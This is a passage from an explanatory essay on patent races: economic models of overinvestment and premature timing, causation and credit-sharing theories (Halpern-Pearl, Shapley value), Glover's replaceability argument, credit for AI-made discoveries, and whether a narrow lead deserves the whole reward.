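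Overconfidence may be one reason races waste the prize. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) models players who overestimate how much their spending improves their chances. More overconfidence always draws in more competitors, and together they can spend more than the prize is worth. But when players are few and already very overconfident, becoming more so makes them spend less.

### What one more laboratory adds

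A model by Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, brings in the date of the invention. Each laboratory succeeds at random, and its chance of success in the next month does not depend on how long it has already worked. If one laboratory succeeds at an average rate of h times a year, it needs 1/h years on average. With n such laboratories the rates add up, so the first success comes after 1/(nh) years on average. The nth laboratory to join therefore brings the expected date forward by

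1/((n − 1)h) − 1/(nh) = 1/(n(n − 1)h) years

Suppose that h is 1, so a laboratory working alone would need a year on average, that the winner's patent is worth 1,000, and that the public gains 100 for each year sooner the invention comes, as in the earlier example. Each of n equal laboratories has one chance in n of winning.

| Laboratory to join | Brings the expected date forward by | Value of that to the public | Its own expected winnings |
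|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 6 months | 50 | 500 |
| Third | 2 months | 17 | 333 |
| Fifth | 18 days | 5 | 200 |
| Tenth | 4 days | 1 | 100 |

The fifth laboratory expects to win 40 times what it adds. Most of its expected winnings would otherwise have gone to the other four.

If it costs 40 to take part, the public does best with two laboratories, because the second adds 50 in benefit and the third only 17. But joining remains profitable until there are 25 laboratories, which together spend the whole prize of 1,000. The last 23 cost 920 and bring the invention forward by about five and a half months, which is worth 46 to the public.

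Loury's firms can also choose how much to spend on working faster. He found that each firm spends less as the number of rivals grows, though the first success still comes sooner. Each firm still spends more than is best for society, because it ignores how its own speed reduces its rivals' chances. Too many firms also join the race. Loury's analysis sets aside any difference between the invention's value to the winner and its value to everybody else.

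Loury assumed that firms pay for all their research at the start. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market structure and innovation*, added running costs that firms pay only until one of them succeeds. In their model, each firm spends at a higher rate when it has more rivals, the opposite of Loury's result, because the race ends sooner and the firm pays the running costs for less time. Their model still supports Loury's conclusions that firms overspend and that too many of them join the race.

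### Starting too early

A race can waste a prize even if only one firm ever spends anything. In *Optimal timing of innovations*, Yoram Barzel (1968) concluded that racing makes projects happen too early.

A hypothetical project costs 1,000 whenever a firm begins it. If it existed today, it would bring benefits of 30 a year, and this figure grows by 3 percent a year as the market expands. The interest rate is 6 percent. Delaying the project by a year saves 60 in interest but gives up that year's benefit, so it is best to wait until the benefit reaches 60 a year, in about 23 years.

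Now suppose the first firm to start collects all the benefits forever. A firm that planned to wait 23 years would lose to one that started after 22, which would lose to one that started after 21. Firms keep undercutting one another until an earlier start would lose money. Here that point is today, because benefits that start at 30 a year and grow by 3 percent a year are worth exactly 1,000 at 6 percent interest, which equals the cost. If the firm had waited for the best date, its profit would have been worth 250 in today's money. The race reduces this profit to zero, and the public gains nothing in return because the winner collects all the benefits.

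*The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) surveys similar models of firms deciding when to adopt a technology that somebody else has invented. If the firms can commit to a date in advance, the first to adopt earns more than the second. If they can't, they try to adopt before each other until going first is no more profitable than going second.

Other firms have reasons to wait, such as learning from an early adopter's mistakes or getting a better version. The basic oxygen furnace, a much better way of making steel, dates from 1949, but no major American steelmaker adopted it until 1964. Barzel's problem is more likely with patented inventions, because a firm that waits may get nothing.

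### Private gains from knowing first

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, explained why people may pay a great deal to learn something slightly before everyone else, even if society gains nothing. He distinguished foreknowledge, which is knowing early what will become obvious in time, such as next year's weather, from discovery, which is finding what would otherwise stay hidden, such as the properties of a material.

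In one of his examples, everyone owns claims that will pay 200 units of corn if next year is good and 80 if it is bad. People can trade these claims at a price of 0.3 per unit of good-year corn and 0.5 per unit of bad-year corn. One person secretly learns that the year will be good. She sells her bad-year claims for 40 and uses the money to buy claims to 133 more units of good-year corn. Her gain comes entirely from the people she traded with, who now hold worthless bad-year claims.

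If everybody had learned the news at once, nobody would have bought the bad-year claims, and each person would still have ended up with 200 units. The community should therefore pay nothing for the news, although one person would pay a lot to have it alone. The news becomes useful if people can act on it, for instance by investing in production that pays off in a good year. Hirshleifer calculated that even then, a person gains far more from knowing it privately than from everybody knowing it.

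Disagreement about who will win makes the waste worse. Suppose a horse race costs $100 to run, and knowing which horse is fastest is worth $5 to society because it helps breeders. An owner who is sure his horse will win, and expects to make $90 by betting on it, will not pay for the race alone. Two such owners cannot both be right, but they will pay for the race together.

Hirshleifer thought that inventors could profit in the same way. Eli Whitney patented the cotton gin in 1794 and spent years trying, mostly without success, to stop others from copying it. But he was the first to know that cotton would become much cheaper to process, and could have speculated in cotton or in land suitable for growing it. Such profits would have been transfers from other traders, on top of anything he earned from the gin itself.

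Economists usually argued that there is too little research because inventors collect only part of the benefit. Hirshleifer argued that speculative gains push toward too much. He didn't conclude that patents were unnecessary, because an inventor may have little money to speculate with, and cotton prices depend on much besides the cotton gin. The speculative profit also has no fixed relation to the invention's usefulness.

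His distinction applies to close races. An invention is a discovery when nobody else is close to making it, but if a rival will announce the same thing in three weeks, finishing first is more like having three weeks' foreknowledge.

### When a small lead ends the race

In Loury's model no laboratory can pull ahead, because past work does not improve its chances. In the first model in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, a firm that has done more research is more likely to succeed soon. The patent is valuable enough for one firm to pursue profitably, but not for two if both persist to the end.

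A firm that starts slightly earlier than its rival will have more experience for as long as both keep working. It will therefore be the first to reach the point where it can expect to break even despite the competition, and from then on it will never give up. The rival, still expecting a loss, will have to quit. Both firms can foresee this, so the rival never enters, even though it would have had almost as good a chance of winning. Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption, where ε stands for an arbitrarily small lead.

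Rivals compete for longer if the one behind can overtake. If research comes in stages, the firm behind may finish the first stage sooner by luck. Firms may also not see immediately what their rivals are doing, which gives the one behind time to catch up.

In a model of this second kind, a firm can take one step towards the invention in each period, or two steps at more than twice the cost. Suppose the patent is worth 1,000, one step costs 100 and a double step costs 300. If two firms are level with two steps to go, both take the double step and tie, spending 600 between them to finish in one period. A firm without a rival would have spent 200 and finished in two periods. If one firm falls two or more steps behind, it gives up, and the leader then takes one step per period.

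A larger prize makes the firms race harder. If the patent were worth 1,400, two firms tied at four steps away from it would both work at the expensive pace, and would together spend 1,200 on something a single firm could have done for 400. The public loses from the larger prize unless the extra speed is worth at least 800.

A decisive early lead saves money by ending duplicated work, but it also removes the competition. The public then depends on one firm, which can work at whatever pace suits it.

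### Patent races that were nearly tied

These models don't show how common such races are. Thompson and Kuhn (2017) found a way to identify them in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?* The patent office keeps applications secret for a while, so two firms can apply for the same invention without knowing about each other, as Thompson explains in IPWatchdog's *How Patent Races Impact Innovation* (2020). Thompson and Kuhn found that this happens often, most of all in information technology. The official contests over who invented first, which Clancy counted, were much rarer, perhaps because two applications can overlap without leading to a contest.

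In a 2019 talk, Thompson and Kuhn described patent races in practice as "Winner Takes More", because both firms typically get patents and compete only for the part where their applications overlap. The prize in an ordinary patent race is therefore smaller than in winner-take-all models, and the runner-up gets something for its spending.

Thompson and Kuhn measured the effect of winning by comparing firms that narrowly won a patent race with firms that narrowly lost, since the two groups should otherwise be much alike. Winning leads a firm to do 14 percent more follow-on research, Thompson told MIT Sloan, while losers are almost three times as likely to abandon the invention. Losers that continue may have to redesign the invention to avoid the winner's patent. Sometimes the redesign produces a useful alternative, but often it probably just adds cost.

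Hong (2024), in *Beyond the finish line*, argues that losing a patent race leads firms to innovate more than winning does, because of how managers respond to the loss. This needn't contradict Thompson and Kuhn, who studied research that builds on the contested invention. Hong considers everything the firm does afterwards, and a firm could drop the lost project and work harder on others.

### When a race is worth its cost

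Economists' main reply is that inventions are worth far more to the public than to the inventor. William Nordhaus estimated that inventors keep only a small share of the value. Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen compared how much a firm's research helps other firms by giving them ideas they can use, which economists call spillovers, with how much it hurts them by taking some of their customers. They found that the spillovers outweighed the lost business, which suggests that firms do too little research overall. *Contracting for technological information* also cites evidence that the private returns to research are disappointing.

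These are averages over all kinds of research, and they do not show that a fifth laboratory should join four others on the same problem. The random-arrival model can help to separate the two questions. If the public gains v for each year by which the result comes sooner, the nth laboratory adds at least as much as it expects to win when

n − 1 ≤ v / (hV)

The right-hand side is large if the public benefits much more than the winner does, or if the problem is so hard that one laboratory would take many years to solve it. With the figures used earlier (v = 100, h = 1 and V = 1,000) it is only 0.1, so even the second laboratory wins more than it adds.

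Suppose the problem is ten times as hard, so that one laboratory would need ten years on average, and the public gains 1,000 a year from the solution while the patent is still worth only 1,000. The right-hand side is then 10, and each of the first eleven laboratories adds at least as much to the public's expected gain as it expects to win. Twenty-five laboratories still join if taking part costs 40 as before, although 16 would be best for the public.

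That is still too many, but the race is well worth its cost. Compared with leaving the work to one laboratory, the other 24 cost 960 and bring the result forward by 9.6 years, which is worth 9,600. In the easier problem, the 24 extra laboratories also cost 960, but the gain is worth 96.

Parallel attempts are also worth more when each might never succeed, whereas in Loury's model every attempt eventually does. Suppose each laboratory has a 40 percent chance of ever succeeding, independent of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is 40 percent with one laboratory, 64 percent with two and 78 percent with three. If the invention is worth 1,000 and each attempt costs 100, the third attempt is worth making because it adds 144 on average, but the fourth adds only 86. If the successful laboratories have equal chances of winning a prize of 1,000, nine laboratories can profitably enter.

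This calculation assumes that the laboratories try different things. If they all use the same method and it cannot work, nine laboratories will fail just as one would. If Dasgupta and Maskin were right that rivals choose projects that are too similar, the extra attempts are worth less than calculated here.

Laboratories may also not know whether a problem can be solved. In a model by Moscarini and Squintani (2003), two firms have different private information about this, and each can see only whether the other is still trying. The firm that stays in longer may be the one whose information was too optimistic. The two firms can spend either more or less than would be best for society.

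A larger prize attracts more research but may not bring the result sooner. In *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, Kim and Poggi (2025) model firms that may discover a better method on the way to the final invention and must decide whether to reveal it. If the reward for winning is too large, they keep the method secret, and their rivals go on working with the worse one. Strong protection for firms that already use an invention when somebody else patents it can have the same effect, presumably because secrecy is then less risky.

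## Measuring what the winner contributed

One way to judge whether a prize is too large is to compare it with the winner's contribution. In the example of the two laboratories, A's causal contribution was all the work behind an invention worth 1,000 units, while its counterfactual contribution was only the three-week lead, worth about 5.8 units.

The two accounts differ only when somebody else is close to making the invention. If nobody but A would have made it within the ten years, A's contribution is 1,000 on both accounts.

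### Two stones and one bottle

Philosophers discuss a simple version of this race. Suzy and Billy each throw a stone at a bottle. Suzy's stone gets there first and breaks it. Billy's flies through the place where the bottle stood, and would have broken the bottle if Suzy had not thrown. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) credits the example to the philosopher Ned Hall.

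Most people would say that Suzy broke the bottle. But under the but-for test, the usual legal test of causation, something causes an effect only if the effect would not have happened without it. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, and it would have broken without Billy's, so by this test neither throw caused it to break.

Lewis (2000), in *Causation As Influence*, used "redundant causation" for cases with two potential causes, either of which would have been enough to produce the effect. He reserved "overdetermination" for symmetrical cases, such as two stones that hit a bottle at the same instant, where he thought it unclear whether to call both throws causes or neither. If Suzy's stone hits first, the case is preemption, because her throw clearly broke the bottle and the other was a backup. By this definition a race with a winner is also preemption, however short the lead,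 and only an exact tie is overdetermination.

David Lewis had first tried, in 1973, to explain preemption through chains of events in which each step depends on the one before. Suppose two assassins take aim and the second holds his fire when he sees the first one shoot. Once the bullet is in the air, the victim's death depends on it, because the second assassin has already given up. The bullet depends on the first assassin's decision to shoot, so a chain connects that decision to the death. This explanation works for a laboratory whose rival drops out on hearing that it has started, but not for Suzy, because Billy's stone is already in flight and the bottle would break even if her stone vanished in mid-air.

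By 2000 Lewis preferred to ask how the effect would have changed if the cause had been slightly different. If Suzy had thrown sooner, or used a heavier stone, the bottle would have broken sooner or differently. The same changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference. If A had chosen another design, the world would have received a different invention first, whereas B's choices had no effect on what A announced.

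One objection is that Lewis's theory counts too many things as causes. In an example by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, December rain delays a forest fire from January to February. The rain influences when and how the forest burns, but few people would say it caused the fire. *The metaphysics of causal models*, a paper on the same problem, objects that Lewis's theory gets the bottle case right only by tracking the symptoms of causation.

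Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl instead described the case with equations, in which each variable is 1 if an event happens and 0 if it does not.

- Suzy's stone hits = Suzy throws
- Billy's stone hits = Billy throws, and Suzy's stone does not hit
- The bottle breaks = Suzy's stone hits, or Billy's stone hits

If Suzy does not throw, Billy's stone hits the bottle and it still breaks. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) allows the test to hold other facts fixed as they actually were. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's stone did not hit the bottle, the bottle survives when Suzy does not throw, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw fails the test because Suzy's stone breaks the bottle whether he throws or not, and holding other facts fixed does not change this.

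It is odd to imagine a perfectly aimed stone missing an intact bottle, but the purpose is to isolate the process that actually broke it. Hall argued that "cause" covers two relations, production and dependence. On this view, Suzy's throw produced the breakage, although the breakage did not depend on it. In much the same way, A produced the invention, although the invention did not depend on A.

Philosophers still disagree about the general theory of causation. Halpern writes that he knows no convincing way to show that a definition of it is right. Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that even sophisticated counterfactual theories get some standard cases wrong. But these theories were all built to give the same answer about Suzy, and they support the ordinary view that A caused the invention even though B would have produced it without A.

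### Dividing the 1,000

Establishing that A caused the invention does not establish how much A contributed. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern propose measuring a person's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes that would make the outcome depend on that person. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, each winning voter has a responsibility of 1. In one won by 11 to 0, five others would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6.

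Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first and breaks it. "Responsibility and Blame" gives Suzy a responsibility of 1/2, because the outcome depends on her throw once Billy's is removed, and gives Billy 0. In a priority race, the winner A would also get 1/2, whether the runner-up B was three weeks or nine years behind. These figures are not shares of a total, since the responsibilities of eleven voters in a unanimous election add up to 11/6. Suzy's 1/2 also depends on excluding a case in which Billy throws accurately and misses. Halpern's later test uses exactly that case and changes nothing else, so the same formula would then give Suzy 1.

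One could credit A with all 1,000 units it caused and B with nothing. If one instead credits each laboratory with the difference it made, A gets 5.8 units and B still gets nothing, because removing B alone changes nothing. That leaves 994.2 units credited to nobody, although the world would have lost all 1,000 without either laboratory.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, divides the whole amount among the parties. Each party's share is the amount it adds when the parties join one at a time, averaged over every possible order. A alone can produce 1,000 and B alone 994.2, and together they produce 1,000.

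| Order of joining | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1,000 | 0 |
| B, then A | 5.8 | 994.2 |
| Average | 502.9 | 497.1 |

A therefore gets about 503 and B about 497. The gap between them is 5.8, the value of A's lead.

Now suppose that both laboratories relied on earlier research, C, that anyone could read. Without C, the laboratories produce nothing, alone or together, and C produces nothing by itself.

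| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| B, C, A | 5.8 | 0 | 994.2 |
| C, A, B | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 5.8 | 994.2 | 0 |
| Average | 168.6 | 165.7 | 665.7 |

C gets two thirds because nothing can replace it, while A and B can replace each other. The three accounts now give very different results.

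| Account | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Difference made | 5.8 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,005.8 |
| Shapley value | 168.6 | 165.7 | 665.7 | 1,000 |

The Shapley value is the only way of dividing a joint gain that meets four conditions. The shares always add up to the total gain, parties that add equal amounts to every combination of the others get equal shares, a party that never adds anything gets nothing, and each party's shares from two separate projects add up to its share when the two are treated as one.

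The method needs a value for every combination of parties, including those that never existed, such as B working alone. If B would have been stuck for two years without A's announcement, B alone is worth 800, and the division without C becomes 600 for A and 400 for B.

The calculation also needs a list of parties, and there is often no obvious place to stop, since calculus, electricity and the laboratory's landlord could all be included. If a third laboratory would have finished six weeks after A, then leaving C out, the three laboratories' shares are 338, 332 and 329. A's share has fallen by a third, although A did the same work and had the same lead. Splitting C into two equally necessary pieces of research raises their combined share from 666 to 832 and cuts A's to 85.

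Giving every order equal weight is a further assumption, because it treats B as though it could just as easily have been first, when A was. In the bottle example, the method gives Billy almost half the credit for breaking the bottle, even though his stone never touched it.

### Paying for each kind of contribution

A reward for causing the result is the easiest to administer, because it can be based on records of who did what, without guessing what a rival would have done. It also doesn't shrink because someone elsewhere was working on the same invention. But it still depends on rivals, since B would have received everything for the same work if A had been a month slower. It also can't give everyone who helped cause the result its full value, because A and C together would be owed twice what the invention is worth.

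If each laboratory must spend 300, payment by difference made still gives one of them good reason to start, because a laboratory that works alone makes a difference of about 1,000. If B can see that A has started, B can expect almost nothing and does better to stay out, so the world gets the invention for 300 instead of 600. Each laboratory's reward matches what its entry adds, which is also the test of whether one more entrant is worth having.

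The scheme works less well when each laboratory must decide without knowing whether the other will start. In the simplest model, each starts with a probability of about 70 percent, because entering then brings 300 on average, just enough to cover the cost. There is a 49 percent chance that both start and a 9 percent chance that neither does.

Paying A for the difference it made also means someone must estimate how far behind B was. A has a reason to claim that B was years away, and to keep B from finishing. B gets nothing whatever the estimate, so it has little reason to produce its records. The estimate is easier where an outside body already holds dated evidence, as in structural biology.

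The best argument for Shapley shares is that the runner-up's work was worth something before anyone knew who would win. B was insurance against A's failure, and a scheme that pays only the winner pays nothing for that insurance when A succeeds. But Shapley shares can also attract too many laboratories, depending on whether the calculation includes C, the earlier research. Without C, close finishers get nearly equal shares, so three laboratories can afford to enter, as they could when rivals shared a prize equally. With C, a single laboratory gets 500, but two would get less than 170 each and lose money, so only one can afford to enter.

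The researchers behind C have usually been paid a salary already, and many are dead. Their share is better understood as a limit on what A and B can claim, or as a reason to spend public money on more open research.

### If I don't do it, someone else will

The same reasoning applies when the result is harmful. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) discusses a variant in which Billy waits with a stone and throws it only if Suzy doesn't, so the bottle breaks either way. Under the Halpern-Pearl test, which holds fixed the fact that Billy did not throw, Suzy caused the breakage.

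The philosopher Jonathan Glover took up the moral side of this in a 1975 essay, whose Polish translation is *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). In his example, a scientist accepts a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that if he refuses, someone else will do it. Glover remarks that people could defend almost any wicked job this way, including a hired killer's. Frontier laboratories reason similarly when they say that rivals would build a dangerous system anyway.

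Few people accept the hired killer's excuse that someone else would do the job anyway, but Glover thought it surprisingly hard to refute for anyone who judges actions by their consequences. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he rejected the common reply of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. A full description of the scientist's action must include the fact that a qualified replacement would accept the job. If everyone in that position took the job, the result would be the same as when one of them does.

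Glover found arguments from side effects more promising. A scientist who turns down the weapons job may find useful research to do instead, while the person who replaces him might not otherwise have done anything as useful. His refusal may also make weapons research slightly less respectable among his colleagues. Taking the job and working slowly on purpose would mean constant deception, which could spread to the rest of his life. But Glover admitted that the balance may favour taking the job if the scientist has a large family, no influence and no other prospects.

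In a race, side effects can make the winner's contribution larger or smaller than an estimate based on lead time alone. If A's staff would otherwise have solved a neglected problem, their contribution is 5.8 minus the value of that solution, and the result could easily be negative.

Glover also separated cases in which one person makes no difference from those in which the difference is too small to notice. In his example, 100 bandits each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 plates. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, but the villagers go hungry again. Glover's answer, which the Pomona College course notes *Making No Difference* (2021) call the principle of divisibility, is that if 100 such acts together do a noticeable harm, each one does a hundredth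 of it.

This looks like the Shapley value, which would also divide the harm equally, but Glover applied the principle only where harm is a matter of degree. An election has a sharp threshold, and he thought an extra vote for a candidate who has already won contributes nothing to the victory. In the 11 to 0 election, a single vote therefore scores 0 under Glover's principle, 1/6 under Chockler and Halpern's measure, and 1/11 under the Shapley value. An invention is partly like an election, since one working version is enough and B's second version adds nothing. But the invention's arrival date is a matter of degree, and A gets 5.8 for that.

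Some people turn down the weapons job simply because they are unwilling to be the one who does it. Glover called this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that lies may rule the world, but not through him. Under this principle, a person's causal contribution matters morally even when the outcome would be the same without it. Glover objected that it can put keeping one's own hands clean ahead of other people's lives. In an example by Bernard Williams, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and offer to free nineteen if a visitor shoots one himself. If he refuses in order to keep his hands clean, all twenty die.

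Glover thought the principle attracts people partly because they confuse judging an action with judging a person. We may admire someone for refusing to kill and still think he chose wrongly. Similarly, a researcher deciding whether to join a race should ask what difference joining would make, while a committee honouring a discoverer may reasonably look at what the person did. A prize announced in advance has to both guide researchers' decisions and honour the winner.

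If being replaceable doesn't reduce the weapons scientist's blame for making a weapon, it is not obvious why it should reduce A's credit for making a vaccine. One possible reason is that we blame the scientist for being willing to do harm, which is true of him whether or not someone else would have made the weapon, whereas a large prize costs other people money. That would justify limiting the payment, but not denying that A made the discovery. Whether either kind of contribution makes a reward deserved is a separate question.

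### When an AI system makes the discovery

The choice between these accounts now matters in practice for AI. Ross King worked on Adam, a laboratory robot that proposed hypotheses about yeast and ran experiments to test them. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) proposes giving an AI system credit for a discovery only if the system contributed causally and the discovery would probably not have happened without it.

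Without the second condition, a company could announce that its system had made a discovery when the system had only sped up routine calculations that a student could have done. But a microscope can also be necessary to a discovery, so the conditions need to be paired with an account of what the system did. King reserves the name "AI Scientist" for systems that combine tasks such as forming hypotheses, testing them and revising their conclusions, which would rule out a microscope.

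Few winners of close races could meet the second condition. Suzy's throw fails it, and so does A's work if B's discovery three weeks later counts as the same one. B's work fails too, so no one would count as the discoverer. The condition is easier to meet if "without it" refers only to what would have happened by that date, but then a lead of one day would be enough. King's word "probably" allows for doubt about the rival, but it does not settle how long a delay must be to count.

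The condition would also become harder to satisfy as AI systems improve. If several companies' systems could solve a problem, each is replaceable by the others, and none would earn credit for solving it. A weaker system might have earned credit in an earlier year, when it was the only one available. The priority rule does not hold human scientists to this standard. It gives full credit to the first of two people who would each have succeeded alone. There may be good reasons to treat a machine differently, such as that credit does not motivate it, but then the condition is not measuring its contribution the way we measure a person's.

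Another 2026 paper, *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, considers credit and very small royalties within an automated research process, where many programs may contribute to one result. Sharing these among contributors avoids King's all-or-nothing threshold. Software also removes one difficulty with the Shapley value, because researchers can sometimes rerun the process without one component and see what it produces. But they would have to run it with every combination of components, and twenty components have more than a million combinations.

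## Whether a narrow lead earns the whole reward

A's contribution, however we measure it, is not enough to decide whether A should receive 1,000 units and B nothing. That also depends on what A deserves and whether people must deserve a reward to keep it.

*Justice and Personal Desert* (Feinberg, 1970) distinguishes desert and entitlement from eligibility, which people have if nothing disqualifies them. Babcock, a former editor at Libertarianism.org, repeats its example of an American presidential election. A natural-born citizen aged thirty-five or over is eligible. An honest and intelligent candidate with a good programme may deserve to win, but whoever gets a majority of the electoral votes is entitled to the office.

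Feinberg thought desert is always a reason for giving people something, though not always a conclusive one. If the fastest runner in a footrace pulls a muscle and a slower one crosses the line first, the slower runner is entitled to the trophy, even if the faster one deserved it. Similarly, an inventor who narrowly arrives first may be entitled to the whole reward without deserving it. This distinction matters most to legislators deciding what the reward should be.

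### A small difference in performance

Bennett (2025), in *What is Wrong With Winner-Takes-All?*, argues that competitions use performance to judge what people deserve. When a small difference in performance leads to a large difference in reward, either the winner gets more than they deserve or the runner-up gets less. This objection doesn't depend on losers being poor or winners being too rich, and it would apply even if the competition were efficient.

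Suppose the two laboratories started on the same day, and A took three years and B took three weeks longer, so B was about 2 percent slower. *Principles of stakes fairness in sport* (Brown, 2015) lists ten principles for dividing prize money. If speed is the measure of performance and a prize by rank gives the winner twice as much as the runner-up, four of them would divide 1,000 units between A and B as follows.

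| Principle | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal prizes | 500 | 500 |
| In proportion to performance | 505 | 495 |
| By rank, with something for everyone | 667 | 333 |
| Winner takes all | 1,000 | 0 |

Brown points out that awarding prizes by rank can also seem unfair, since the winner may not have performed twice as well as the runner-up.

A could object that the prize should be divided by what each added, not by speed. A gave the world something new, and B did not, so A should get everything. That is a good argument against giving B 495, but by the same measure what A added is worth 5.8 units, so it can't justify a prize of 1,000.

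Another objection is that fairness requires the better competitor to receive more but does not fix how much more. Winner-take-all and a 501 to 499 split both meet that condition. *Fair and consistent prize allocation in competitions* (Dietzenbacher and Kondratev, 2020) studies rules that treat competitors alike whatever their names, never give a better-placed competitor less, and never reduce anyone's prize when the total grows. The rules it describes all lie between equal division and winner-take-all. These weak conditions permit giving A the whole prize but provide no reason to do so.

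Bennett accepts that a winner-take-all reward could occasionally be proportionate, for example if the highest-paid musicians really were a hundred times more talented than the next best. He also accepts that other considerations, perhaps including the need for incentives, can outweigh desert. A single contest worries him less if the losers have plenty of similar opportunities. A large company that loses one patent race can enter another, but a small firm founded to develop a single invention may not survive the loss.

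### Luck in the order of arrival

No laboratory can fully control when an experiment will work or when a key researcher will fall ill. Suppose laboratory A is faster than laboratory B by three weeks on average, but their finishing dates vary by chance, each following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of six months. A will then arrive first in only about 53 races out of 100. If A were faster by two years on average, it would win more than 99 out of 100. A three-week lead is therefore very weak evidence that A is the better laboratory.

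A column on Equitable Growth's *Over at Project Syndicate* (2014) raises the question of what people who were lucky enough to get somewhere first owe to those who would otherwise have got there. A might reply that luck decided only who finished first, and that it took three years of skilled work to get within reach of the invention. This is a fair reply, but B can say the same about its own three years.

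Bennett points out that if luck makes performance a poor guide to desert, the competition fails to reward desert however it divides the prize. The luck argument therefore counts against giving A 505 and B 495 as well as giving A everything. It is more useful as support for the argument about proportion, because the real difference in merit between A and B is probably even smaller than their finishing dates suggest.

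The philosopher David Schmidtz holds, in Babcock's summary, that people can come to deserve a lucky opportunity by making good use of it. A could deserve its head start if it spent the next few years turning a rough invention into a reliable product. Wallace accepted his Linnean Society medal in much this spirit, for his later work on natural selection. But patent holders get their rights before anyone knows how they will use them, and can keep them without developing the invention.

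### The same work, done equally well

B ran its own experiments and ended up with an invention as good as A's, so if people deserve rewards for effort or skill, B deserves as much as A. If they deserve rewards for the benefit they bring, A deserves 5.8 and B nothing, so A doesn't deserve 1,000 on either view.

If laboratory A makes an invention just before laboratory B, the obvious argument that A deserves the whole reward and B none is that A actually brought the invention into the world. But earlier researchers whose work both laboratories relied on also helped cause the invention, and a patent pays them nothing. In a thesis on the philosophy of patents, Binns concludes that under any plausible conception of desert, workable alternatives could distribute rewards better than the patent system.

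The argument from equal work is less convincing when the runner-up finishes much later. Suppose B had finished thirty years after A, without hearing of A's invention. B's effort and skill could have been just as great, but few people would want to pay B the same. One could say that B achieved less because tools had improved in those thirty years. That explains why a very late inventor might deserve less than A, but it doesn't apply to one who finishes three weeks later, because tools hardly change in that time.

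### What each reply supports

A's strongest reply is that the race was open and everybody knew the rules. B entered knowing that only one laboratory would get the patent, and would have taken the whole reward if it had been three weeks faster. Musical chairs is also winner-take-all, and Brown notes that few people complain about its single prize. If the rules promised the winner 1,000, this reply supports A's entitlement to all of it. But it would support an entitlement to 50 or 50,000 just as well, so it cannot show that 1,000 was a reasonable amount to promise.

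B's agreement also counts for less than it would in a game. Brown observes that people generally choose to enter sporting contests but can end up in a divorce case without consenting. An inventor can also be in a patent race without knowing it, and the customers who pay the patent holder's higher price never entered the race.

A can also say that being first is an achievement in itself. An Olympic champion who wins by a hundredth of a second still gets the whole gold medal, and nobody asks for it to be shared. Brown agrees that there is "something special about being the winner" and that it may justify a larger share than performance alone would. But he thinks winner-take-all suits honours better than prize money, and most professional sports pay the losers something.

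Brown chooses a prize structure by asking why people hold the competition. Spectators watch a sprint largely to see who is fastest, so the order of finish is the point of the event. Governments grant patents to get inventions, and it matters little to the public which laboratory was three weeks faster. The comparison with sport therefore supports recognising A as the first inventor, and perhaps paying it a bonus, but not letting A stop B from using B's own work. Bennett notes that a reward should also fit the achievement it rewards, so a runner who wins a race may deserve the gold medal but not the other runners' property.

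Many people feel that winning deserves a large reward, however small the margin. Björn Bartling and colleagues showed more than 7,000 Americans how a winner and a runner-up had performed and what they had earned, and let them move money from one to the other. According to *Fairness in Winner-Take-All Competitions* (2026), a summary from the Norwegian School of Economics, about a third moved nothing. Respondents accepted more inequality when the winner had won through performance rather than luck, even by the smallest possible margin. A wider margin made only a modest difference. The researchers found the same pattern among Norwegian business students.

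These results count against Bennett's claim that his argument matches common intuitions, since most participants did not make the reward depend closely on the margin. But they didn't support giving A the whole prize either. On average they left winners with about two thirds of the money, which would be about 667 units for A. The participants were dividing money between two strangers, and didn't have to consider what the public paid for an invention or whether the loser could go on using it.

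A third reply is that every cut-off produces near misses. Somebody always fails an examination by one mark, and a rule that gave B a share would leave a laboratory that finished a little after B just as disappointed. So a near miss does not make a rule unfair, but rules differ in how much someone loses by a near miss. Under winner-take-all, B loses the whole 1,000 by finishing three weeks after A, while a reward that grew steadily with the length of the lead would have no sudden drop. The reply therefore supports some prize for A, and works best where a prize can't be divided, such as a single job.

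The fourth reply is that A also risked ending up with nothing. This supports a prize of about 600, enough to repay the gamble on average, but not one of 1,000. Nor does it make A more deserving than B, because B took the same risk and lost its 300.

A poker player who takes this kind of gamble wins the other players' stakes. A patent holder is paid by customers, and the loser has already spent its 300 on research. It is hard to see how the risk alone could justify making customers fund the reward when they took no part in the gamble. The usual answer is that they benefit from the invention, and in this case A's work gives it to them three weeks sooner.

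Feinberg doubted that anyone deserves an income in the way that a winner deserves a prize. He thought people could deserve income only as compensation, for example for unpleasant work such as collecting rubbish. Both laboratories would receive compensation for the burdens of research. He also thought that unequal incomes could be justified because they encourage useful work, but he regarded that as separate from desert.

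### Nozick on independent inventors

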